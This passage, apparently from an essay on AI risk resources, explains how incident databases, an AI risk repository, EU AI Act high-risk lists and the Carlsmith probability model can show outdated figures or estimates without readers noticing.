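A report at least usually has a date on the front, so someone reading one from 2021 knows to be careful, but the date doesn't show which claims no longer hold.

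An editor can correct one row of a database and leave the rest, but rows that nobody has added can mislead readers. If the editors of an incident database stopped work in March, a search for incidents in June would find none, and a careless reader could conclude that none had happened. Old versions also survive in other places. The MIT initiative's page and Credo AI's testimonial still give the repository's older figures of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 documents, which are true but behind the current 1,725 from 74. A company that copied the table into its own product has to notice the new edition and merge it.

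Formal vocabularies can also go out of date when the law changes. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the Act allows for changes to its list of high-risk uses. If the list changes, a program that checks products against the old one will keep giving definite answers until someone edits it. Language models could make that editing easier, provided someone checks the result.

Outdated estimates are hardest to notice in a probability model, because it calculates a new result whenever someone moves a slider. A visitor to the Carlsmith model today can combine her own estimates with those that the reviewers gave in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the result will look current. The modellers could prevent this by storing a date with every estimate and displaying the oldest date beside the result.
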